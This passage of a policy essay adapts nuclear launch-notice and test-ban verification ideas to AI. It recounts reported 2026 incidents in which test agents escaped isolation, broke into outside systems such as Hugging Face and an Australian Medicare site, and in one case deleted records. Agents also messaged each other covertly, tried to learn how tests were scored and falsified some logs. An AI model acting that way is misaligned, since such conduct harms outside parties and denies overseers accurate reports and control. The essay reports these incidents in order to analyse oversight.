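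With the illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0, the state prefers peace to even a successful surprise attack, so it has no reason to strike a rival it believes to be peaceful. But it will strike if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to attack.

Schelling expressed the same test as a ratio. The odds of an attack must exceed the loss from striking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. Here, striking by mistake loses 0.4, the difference between peace and striking first, and waiting by mistake loses 0.6. The odds must therefore exceed 2 to 3, which is again a chance above 40%.

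If the state has a second-strike force, an attack would still be a catastrophe but would no longer disarm it, so b rises to 0.5. The limit then rises from 40% to 80%, and the state can tolerate twice as much suspicion before it strikes. If the rival also has a second-strike force, it will hit back, so a falls too. With a at 0.4 and b still at 0.5, even a state certain of an attack would do better to wait.

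Nuclear weapons on both sides therefore do not guarantee deterrence. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already questioned the common belief that they do. Schelling compared two nuclear powers with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, each of whom can kill the other only by drawing first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by hurrying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with different payoffs: the smaller the chance of destroying a rival's arsenal in one blow, the bigger the prize a state would need before risking a first strike.

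Soviet planners seem to have reasoned in much the same way. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that in the late 1960s they considered launching missiles on warning alone, but decided to rely on weapons that would survive an attack. After an alarm, the military command would wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them".

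### How fear grows

Schelling found that between calculating opponents, fears like the burglar's do not compound a small chance of attack into a large one, though it seems natural that they would. He assumed that each side had some chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, whether through madness, a mistake or a secret taste for war, and that both sides knew these chances. In his example, peace was worth 1, a surprise attack was worth 0.5 to the attacker, and the victim lost 0.5.

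In his example, when each side had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, waiting was worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4. Both sides therefore waited, and the risk of attack from each stayed at 20%. When the chance was 80%, waiting was worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attacked. The threshold was 50%. Below it, worrying about the other side's worries did not make an attack more likely. If one side's chance of an irrational attack passed the threshold, the other would strike in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, would strike as well.

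When people shoot out of nervousness, fear grows step by step because each person's nerves make the other more nervous. Schelling showed that fear can also grow this way between calm, rational governments if they depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and start a war. With the equipment it has, the crew can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. A more frightened government will want its crews to miss fewer planes, so they will mistake more seagulls for planes. Its rival is then more likely to be attacked by mistake and usually has reason to respond the same way.

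Both governments might be safer if they made their warning systems less sensitive. But neither could tell whether the other had kept an agreement to do so, because sensitivity depends partly on orders about how long to wait before firing. Schelling suggested that they improve the systems instead, and that the richer side might even pay for the other's improvements. A launch notice is a very cheap improvement that lets a rival's crew recognise a particular launch as harmless without making them slower to recognise an attack.

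### What a notice adds to a radar track

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in light of new evidence, can show how much a notice helps. Suppose the chance of an attack on some occasion is 1 in 1,000. An attack would produce an alarming radar track 90% of the time. When there is no attack, there is still a 1% chance that an innocent launch produces such a track. These figures are also illustrative, and 1 in 1,000 is much too high for an ordinary day.

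In 100,000 such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and 90 of them would produce a track. The other 99,900 occasions would produce 999 innocent tracks. Only 90 of the 1,089 tracks would come from attacks, so a crew that saw one should put the chance of an attack at about 8%. As a single calculation:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

Now suppose that governments send notices that account for 99 in every 100 innocent tracks, and that attackers never send one.

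| What the crew sees | Tracks from attacks | Innocent tracks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A track, with no system of notices | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| A track that somebody announced | 0 | 989 | 0% |
| A track that nobody announced | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Advance notice lets radar crews recognize announced launches as harmless, but it also makes unannounced launches far more alarming. Attacks are no more common than before, but a harmless launch would usually have been announced. It is therefore dangerous when a notice doesn't reach the people watching the radar, as happened in 1995 when Norway's warning about its research rocket failed to reach the Russian radar crew.

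Without notices, a track means an 8% chance of attack. That is below even the vulnerable state's limit of 40%, so both states would wait. With notices, an unannounced track means a 90% chance, and both would fire, because even the state with a second-strike force has a limit of 80%. If governments really acted on a single track, notices would cause ten mistaken wars in calm times, one for each innocent launch that nobody announced.

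The benefit comes in a crisis. Suppose that tension raises the starting chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Without notices, any track would then mean about an 83% chance of an attack, so every innocent launch could set off a war. Notices would remove that risk for 99 in 100 innocent launches.

Governments do look for more evidence than one track, so the danger in calm times is smaller than the example suggests. But American practice partly resembled the calculation. According to *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, held between 43 and 255 conferences a year from 1977 to 1983 about signals that might have been missiles. Two or fewer a year went on to a formal threat assessment.

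NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and intelligence about the adversary, and it treated positive signs from any two of them as strong evidence of an attack. The intelligence worked much like the prior probability in Bayes' rule. In a tense period it might already point to war, and then one faulty sensor would be enough to produce what NORAD treated as strong evidence of an attack.

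Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) also modeled war by false alarm between the United States and Russia, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. In a version they circulated before publication, their median estimate was just under 1% a year, with a range from 0.02% to 7%, which is too wide to be of much use as a forecast. Their comparison of calm and crisis is more informative, because about half of the average risk came from crises, even though their most likely rate for crises was about one every 50 years and they assumed each would last 13 to 30 days.

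Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) gave a higher estimate in *Accidental Nuclear War*, calculating about a 50% chance of a false alarm bad enough to trigger a strike during a lengthy crisis. They assumed that both superpowers would feel forced to be ready to launch on warning. Podvig's account suggests that Moscow had planned to wait, so their figure is probably too high for the Soviet side. Current practice is less certain because Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

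All such numbers rest on little evidence, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how to treat signals from American warning systems, notes that probabilities estimated from so few cases may be fuzzy.

Another advantage of prior notice is that it arrives before anyone is in a hurry. Barrett and his co-authors assumed that Russian leaders would have between 2 and 23 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, and a minute at most if the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine. Russian leaders could not telephone Washington, get an answer and decide whether to believe it in a minute, but they would not need to if Washington had notified them the day before.

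One reason to send notices routinely, and not only when relations are bad, is that a government may not know its rival is frightened. RAND cites Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, as a crisis that only one side perceived. A government that sent notices only at tense moments could easily overlook such a moment.

### What notice cannot do

Advance notice does not limit weapons. In the simple model, it changes a rival's estimate of p but not a or b. A state could faithfully announce every test of a new missile accurate enough to destroy its rival's silos. The rival would not mistake any of the tests for an attack, but if the missile worked, the rival's b would drop from 0.5 back to 0 and its limit from 80% to 40%. False alarms would be less frequent, but the lower limit would give the rival more reason to act on the next one.

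Nobody can announce a warning system's faults beforehand, either. Warning systems have mistaken weather, wild animals and a training tape for signs of attack, as Barrett and his co-authors recount. In 1980 a failed computer chip made American screens show random numbers of incoming missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officers checked the raw sensor data and found that nobody had launched anything. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation of a launch and reported that the alarm was false.

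Because of such faults, notices would probably explain fewer than 99 in 100 innocent alarms. If they explained only half, the chance that an unannounced track in the example was an attack would be 15% rather than 90%. Notices would then help less in a crisis, but they would also do less harm in calm times.

An incident notice can help where prior notice is impossible. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A government that has had an accident can tell its rival, ask it to take no action, and make clear that it does not suspect the rival of causing the accident. The rival then has less to guess about, including what the other government is thinking. But the message has to arrive quickly, and the government sending it may have something to hide.

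An attacker could also use notice as cover. If half of all attackers sent a false notice first, the chance that an announced track in the example was an attack would be about 4% instead of zero. A false notice covers only what it describes. Notice of one missile bound for the Marshall Islands would not explain fifty heading for Siberia, though an announced exercise gives better cover than an announced launch.

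Schelling thought that in most emergencies it would not be enough for a state "just to tell the truth". It would also have to show that it could not exploit its position even if it wanted to. He distinguished inspections that catch the guilty from arrangements that let the innocent prove their innocence. Advance notice is an arrangement of the second kind, and it is most useful to a state that has nothing to hide on that occasion and wants its rival to know it.

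Advance notice doesn't require either side to trust the other. Schelling (2005) argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, that enemies share an interest in avoiding false alarms and panic whether or not they believe in each other's good faith. He even thought that pretending to trust each other might get in the way.

### When notice is useful

The model and the examples lead to five conditions for useful prior notice:

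- The notice must concern a distinct event. A missile launch happens at a certain time and place, so both sides know what needs announcing. Schelling argued that unwritten limits in war hold only when they rest on obvious differences of kind, such as using nuclear weapons or not using them. A duty to announce "important" or "unusual" activity would invite endless argument, and a rival could never tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened.
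- The sender must know of the event in time. Governments plan missile tests months ahead, but they can't plan a chip failure or an accidental launch. The more alarms that come from events of that sort, the fewer of them notices can explain.
- The receiver must be able to check the notice. A radar crew that has received one can compare it with the missile's actual course. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the promise met with considerable scepticism in the West. Podvig writes that Moscow in fact had neither the means nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces. The truth did little to reassure a rival that had no way of confirming it.
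- The sender must lose little by disclosing the event. The 1988 launch agreement meets this condition by keeping submarines' positions vague. A notice that revealed where a submarine was would make it easier to destroy, and a government would be right to refuse to send it.
- The receiver must not gain by attacking on the news. Once a test missile has flown, there is nothing left to destroy, so advance word of the flight gives a rival no reason to strike. Other news can make an attack more tempting.

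Schelling gave an example of tempting news. Hurricane winds once disabled a very large share of America's B-36 bombers, which were then its main means of retaliation. He argued that it mattered greatly whether an enemy knew only that such things could happen or knew exactly when they had. Suppose that news of grounded bombers raised the value of striking first from 0.6 to 0.95. With b at 0, the enemy's limit would fall from 40% to 5%, so a suspicion it would normally ignore would be enough to make it attack.

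Similarly, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, the day after learning that Russia had ordered a general mobilisation. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before the Russian army was ready, so the news, which its generals read correctly, gave them a reason to hurry. A government might likewise conceal its AI project if it feared that notifying its rivals would prompt them to sabotage it.

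## What would count as a test in AI, and would governments know of it?

A missile launch is a single event, but making an AI model involves thousands of separate trials, nearly all of them inside private companies. Before two countries could promise to warn each other, they would have to agree on which events need a warning. The five main candidates are the start of a large training run, a dangerous result in an evaluation, a model's first use inside the company, its public release, and a military exercise with AI.

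### Five possible triggers

Schmidt proposed in his Noema interview that the start of a training run should count as a test. A company's managers know of a run months ahead, because they have to reserve tens of thousands of chips and set aside the money. A rival might fear that the run would produce a jump in ability that it could not match in time. The notice would need to give little more than the run's start date and rough size, but competitors could use these to work out how much computing power the company has and when to expect its next product.

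The AI company Anthropic has already published the timing of a training run, though no rule required it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anybody in Beijing could therefore read about the run about a month before it was due to start, while the United States and Russia promise each other only 24 hours' notice of a missile launch. But Amodei was announcing a delay, and Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down. A company rushing to overtake its competitors would have much less reason to publish the date.

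Knowing when training started also reveals little about the finished model. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes an internal model from the same family as its next product. OpenAI considers the two distinct because they had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A rival notified only of pretraining would not have known which of them to expect.

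A company can announce that it is about to test a model's ability to break into computers, but it cannot announce what the test will find. The company's testers usually learn the result first, sometimes along with outside testers or a government institute. A dangerous result would give a rival something definite to fear, such as a working method of breaking into its networks. Notifying the rival of that result would also reveal more than other kinds of notice. A detailed notice might help the rival's developers reproduce the result, while a vague one would alarm the rival without explaining the danger.

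Companies also run far too many evaluations to announce each one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one set of hacking tests at OpenAI in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). A promise to announce tests would have to apply to whole series of tests, or only to tests of a certain kind.

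First use inside the company is harder to date, since staff try out unfinished versions during training. Outsiders may not learn of it for months. A rival might fear that the model is speeding up the company's own AI research, or that spies are using it. A notice would show how far the company's private models are ahead of its public ones. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The end of such a wait is a possible dividing line, which a company could announce.

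Public release is easy to identify, and advance notice would reveal only a launch date that the company was about to publish anyway. But by then the model may have existed for months. Other governments might fear what criminals or foreign agencies will do with it, especially if the company publishes the weights, which it can never take back. A few weeks' notice would give those governments time to repair vulnerable computer systems, but it would do little to ease their fear of secret work, because the work would already be over.

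Only a military exercise would be an event that governments plan themselves. Officers know the date and place months ahead, and satellites would reveal much of the activity anyway. A rival might fear that the exercise is cover for an attack, or that a crewless ship will open fire without orders. Existing notice rules would miss some of these exercises because they cover older kinds of force. The 1989 agreement applies only to exercises with heavy bombers. The Vienna Document of 2011, a European confidence-building agreement, requires 42 days' notice mainly of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or large numbers of tanks and guns, but an exercise with thousands of drones could need only a few hundred people. A rule covering every exercise that uses AI would also work poorly, since armed forces use AI software increasingly widely. Horowitz and Scharre's narrower category, autonomous craft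 in disputed areas, would be easier to apply.

Military exercises best meet the conditions for a useful notice, but they are the furthest from the company research that worried Schmidt in 2024. Training runs are the next best choice, because each has a planned start. Evaluations looked like a poor choice until the summer of 2026, because companies ran them on isolated computers and it seemed that nobody outside could mistake one for an attack.

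### When tests reached other people's computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products to see the models' full ability, and it believed the agents being tested could not reach the internet. The agents reached it through a flaw in the system that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reports that they obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

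Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI gave the three researchers more than a thousand full records of the agents' work, but it chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

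Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alert about activity in its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, OpenAI realized that the agents were its own and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

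Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations. The company found a fourth case in August and described it in September. An outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The consequences differed, as Anthropic's September assessment sets out:

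- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
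- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run. The last case was in January 2026, so Anthropic did not learn of it for at least six months. The company says it has notified everyone affected, but does not say how soon after each discovery.

The third group of incidents involved a government. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was gathering information on medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government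 gave to parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after it happened, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch had similarly failed to reach the right people in time.

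Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, but some security experts soon doubted that one had occurred. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an entrance that needed no password. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders had to rely on archived web pages. OpenAI's email, which ABC News later obtained, supports the government's account. The company wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised.

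### Would a warning have helped?

These incidents make the best case so far for warning other countries about AI tests. Unlike a training run, the Hugging Face intrusion was an attack in every respect except that no person had ordered it. If the same agents had entered a Chinese electricity company, its engineers would have seen a skilful and persistent intrusion from American computers and suspected an American intelligence agency. Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warns of such a case in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, in which agents escape from a badly secured laboratory and get into a rival's critical infrastructure. Al-Sayed adds that they could also reach systems that a military uses to control nuclear weapons.

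Prior notice could have helped a little. If OpenAI had announced that it would test hacking ability in July without the usual safeguards, and had named a contact, Hugging Face would have had another possible explanation and someone to ask. But OpenAI thought the tests were sealed off, so it had no reason to warn outsiders.

The notice would also have had to cover much more than hacking tests. The agent in the Medicare case was doing research on public spending. OpenAI's first signs of trouble came from ordinary training in May, when agents that needed missing files tried to get around the limits on their internet access. Training now includes long periods in which a model practises tasks with real software tools, so a training run can disturb other people's computers. A company that trains and tests such agents every day would have to send a warning every day, and a foreign government could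 not use those warnings to tell an accident from an attack.

An incident notice suits these cases better, because it can specify the systems affected and the time. Its first version may still be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. METR wants investigators to find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months but says that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. A government that waited for the full account before warning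 a rival would usually be too late, so the early notice would have to cover only what had happened and leave the reasons for later.

### Governments depend on what companies tell them

In the nuclear agreements, the government that sent a notice was also the one that planned the launch. Al-Sayed argues that this makes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers an incomplete model for AI. Private companies control frontier AI, so a communication line between governments is pointless unless those governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable. Some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed also worries that a channel between states would shift attention away from the developers who caused the failure.

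The argument is persuasive about information, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and the companies themselves knew surprisingly little. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' behaviour on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the alarm to a hacking test and decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the software supply system, and they shut it down, but similar tests resumed two days later. The incident managers did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed the January case. The company later widened the search to about 481 million records.

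Outsiders occasionally find something first, as Hugging Face did when it was the victim. Martin reports that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, used public records of web activity to trace other attempts to get into websites in May and June by agents it linked to OpenAI. A government can also learn of incidents by running tests itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Detecting a training run from outside is harder.

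Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed how the government handled the Medicare incident. The department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* finds that developers have the best view of what their models can do, and that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It recommends that Australia consider compulsory AI safety reports with deadlines. It also criticises the government, whose procedures worked for deliberate cyberattacks but did not help officials recognise something new. As a result, officials were slow to consider what the incident meant beyond one website. The federal government has since said it will set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

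### Reporting rules and compute thresholds

Some governments already require reports from AI developers, and most of these rules start from the amount of computation used in training. Engineers can estimate it before a run begins. For the usual kind of language model, the formula is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text in its training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 that American rules have used.

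The tenfold difference between the thresholds matters for timing. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29. A rule that required notice only after a model had passed the threshold could not give much warning of the training run, especially under the lower threshold.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they report, and when | Status |
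|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | The model, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will; serious incidents "without undue delay" | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | Companies developing models above 10^26 operations | Current and planned training, security measures and results of red teaming | Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 |
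| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; for the larger companies, regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| US voluntary arrangements of 2026 | Companies that choose to take part | Access to models for government testing; internal safety teams and outside auditors | No legal duty to report |

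The EU rule can require developers to notify the EU before training ends, and perhaps before it starts, because the two-week deadline runs from when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this early because they allocate computing power in advance. The Act also applies to foreign developers who put their models on the European market, so the EU may receive a legally required notice about an American company's model when the US government receives none.

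However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it does not cover AI for purely military purposes. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is doubtful whether the European duties would have applied to it.

California's law is unusual in dealing directly with use inside companies, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. One kind is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in July. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Wijk and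 colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they examined, always on a small scale. Lawyers could disagree about whether this met the definition. If it did, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to tell the state's emergency office, which may pass such reports to the federal government.

The rescinded 2023 order came closest to providing the information Schmidt's rule needs, since it required companies to tell the federal government about training they were still planning. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect these reports every quarter and to include runs planned for the following six months, but it never finalized the proposal. With such reports, an American president could have warned China of a training run well before it began.

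The arrangements that replaced the order rely on goodwill. Al-Sayed notes that the US government only encourages companies to give it access to their models, and that there is little independent testing or monitoring. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors might find an incident that managers had missed, but Washington could use their findings to warn another country only if someone passed them on in time. The Medicare case shows how long that can take even when a company reports voluntarily.

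Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As companies buy more chips, more of their runs exceed it, until notices become routine. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so some dangerous models fall below it. A threshold on one run can also miss abilities that a model gains in later training. The EU counts cumulative computation and California includes later fine-tuning, which partly addresses this problem. Neither figure measures what a model can do, but a government can write 10^26 into an agreement. A standard such as "something completely new" would leave each company to decide whether its own model qualified.

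China's rules have a different gap, because they give Beijing some notice of releases but not of training runs. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures do not apply to research that a company keeps to itself. Both governments would need new domestic reporting duties before they could reliably exchange notices of training runs or incidents. By mid-November 2026, neither country had said publicly what would count as a reportable incident for their new AI incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

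## Could a rival check that an AI notice was true and complete?

A government that receives a notice has to check whether the announced event is what the sender says it is and whether the sender left anything out. These checks need different evidence. A radar crew can check an announced missile flight by watching it, but to rule out unannounced launches, it has to watch everywhere else too.

Nuclear rivals learned to check whether a notice was true and complete mostly from a distance, although small underground explosions have long been hard to verify. AI training is harder to check because outsiders can see the buildings and the electricity supply but very little of the work inside.

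### Traces of missiles and explosions

It is hard to launch a long-range missile in secret. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after take-off, and radars can follow its flight. The flight data that Washington and Moscow shared under START I also let each check how the other's missiles performed. A government gains little by omitting a test from its notices if its rival will probably see the missile anyway.

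Nuclear explosions in the open air are hard to hide too. The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan in 1949. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive particles, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more evidence.

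An underground explosion leaves most of its radioactive material in the rock, so outsiders depend mainly on seismographs to detect it. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out what instruments could detect. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports their conclusion that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

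Detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause. In 1958 the scientists worried about telling explosions from earthquakes, and they did not settle how an international body would decide that a doubtful tremor needed a visit. Even three decades later, Ringdal (1989) wrote that no seismic method could reliably tell a small underground nuclear explosion from a chemical explosion of similar size.

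### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban that October. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that might have been nuclear tests. President Eisenhower also hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society to outside observers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

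For three years the two sides bargained over the number of inspections to allow each year. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 a year in August 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. A year later, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean said afterwards that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes. The Soviets believed he had offered two to four, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy to accept the offer, but Kennedy said Dean had never made it.

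In February 1963 the Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, while the Soviets stayed at two or three. In April the American and British ambassadors proposed a total of 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a news report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would allow none, as the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests.

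Neither number of inspections could have provided much certainty. Burr and Montford explain that the American figure of 20 came from the idea of inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. If a secret test looked no more suspicious than the other tremors and inspectors chose at random, 20 inspections would have had about a one-in-five chance of including it.

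| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious tremors first. But moving from three inspections to seven only roughly doubled a small chance of exposure, from 14% to 31%. Whether either risk would deter a cheat is a political question. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would accept an imperfect system because he thought the risk would discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

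*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, draws a lesson for AI from this episode. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from seismologists. Better instruments would have narrowed the disagreement without ending it, since opponents of a ban could always describe another way to cheat. One was decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Decoupling was a real method, but how well it worked depended on the rock and the cheat's engineering, and opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to cheating.

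The 1963 treaty also moved testing underground. An AI agreement that covered only visible work might similarly push developers towards work that outsiders can't see.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons ran into the same difficulty. Arguments over Soviet cheating held it up in the US Senate for years, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* The dispute was over how to estimate the yield of an announced explosion. The same bomb produces a stronger tremor in hard rock than in soft, dry rock, so a seismologist on another continent needs to know the geology.

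The Reagan administration preferred to measure at the site, with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians put an electrical cable into the ground near the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from one end, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tried out their measurement methods on each other's nuclear explosions, one in Nevada on 17 August and the other at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. After the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismic records of the Soviet explosion to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons, below the limit.

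The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the project with making ratification possible in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the measurements.

Both sides knew exactly where and when the bombs would go off, so the experiment showed only that they could check the size of an announced explosion. It could not show whether either country had set off another one somewhere else.

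### The limits of today's test-ban network

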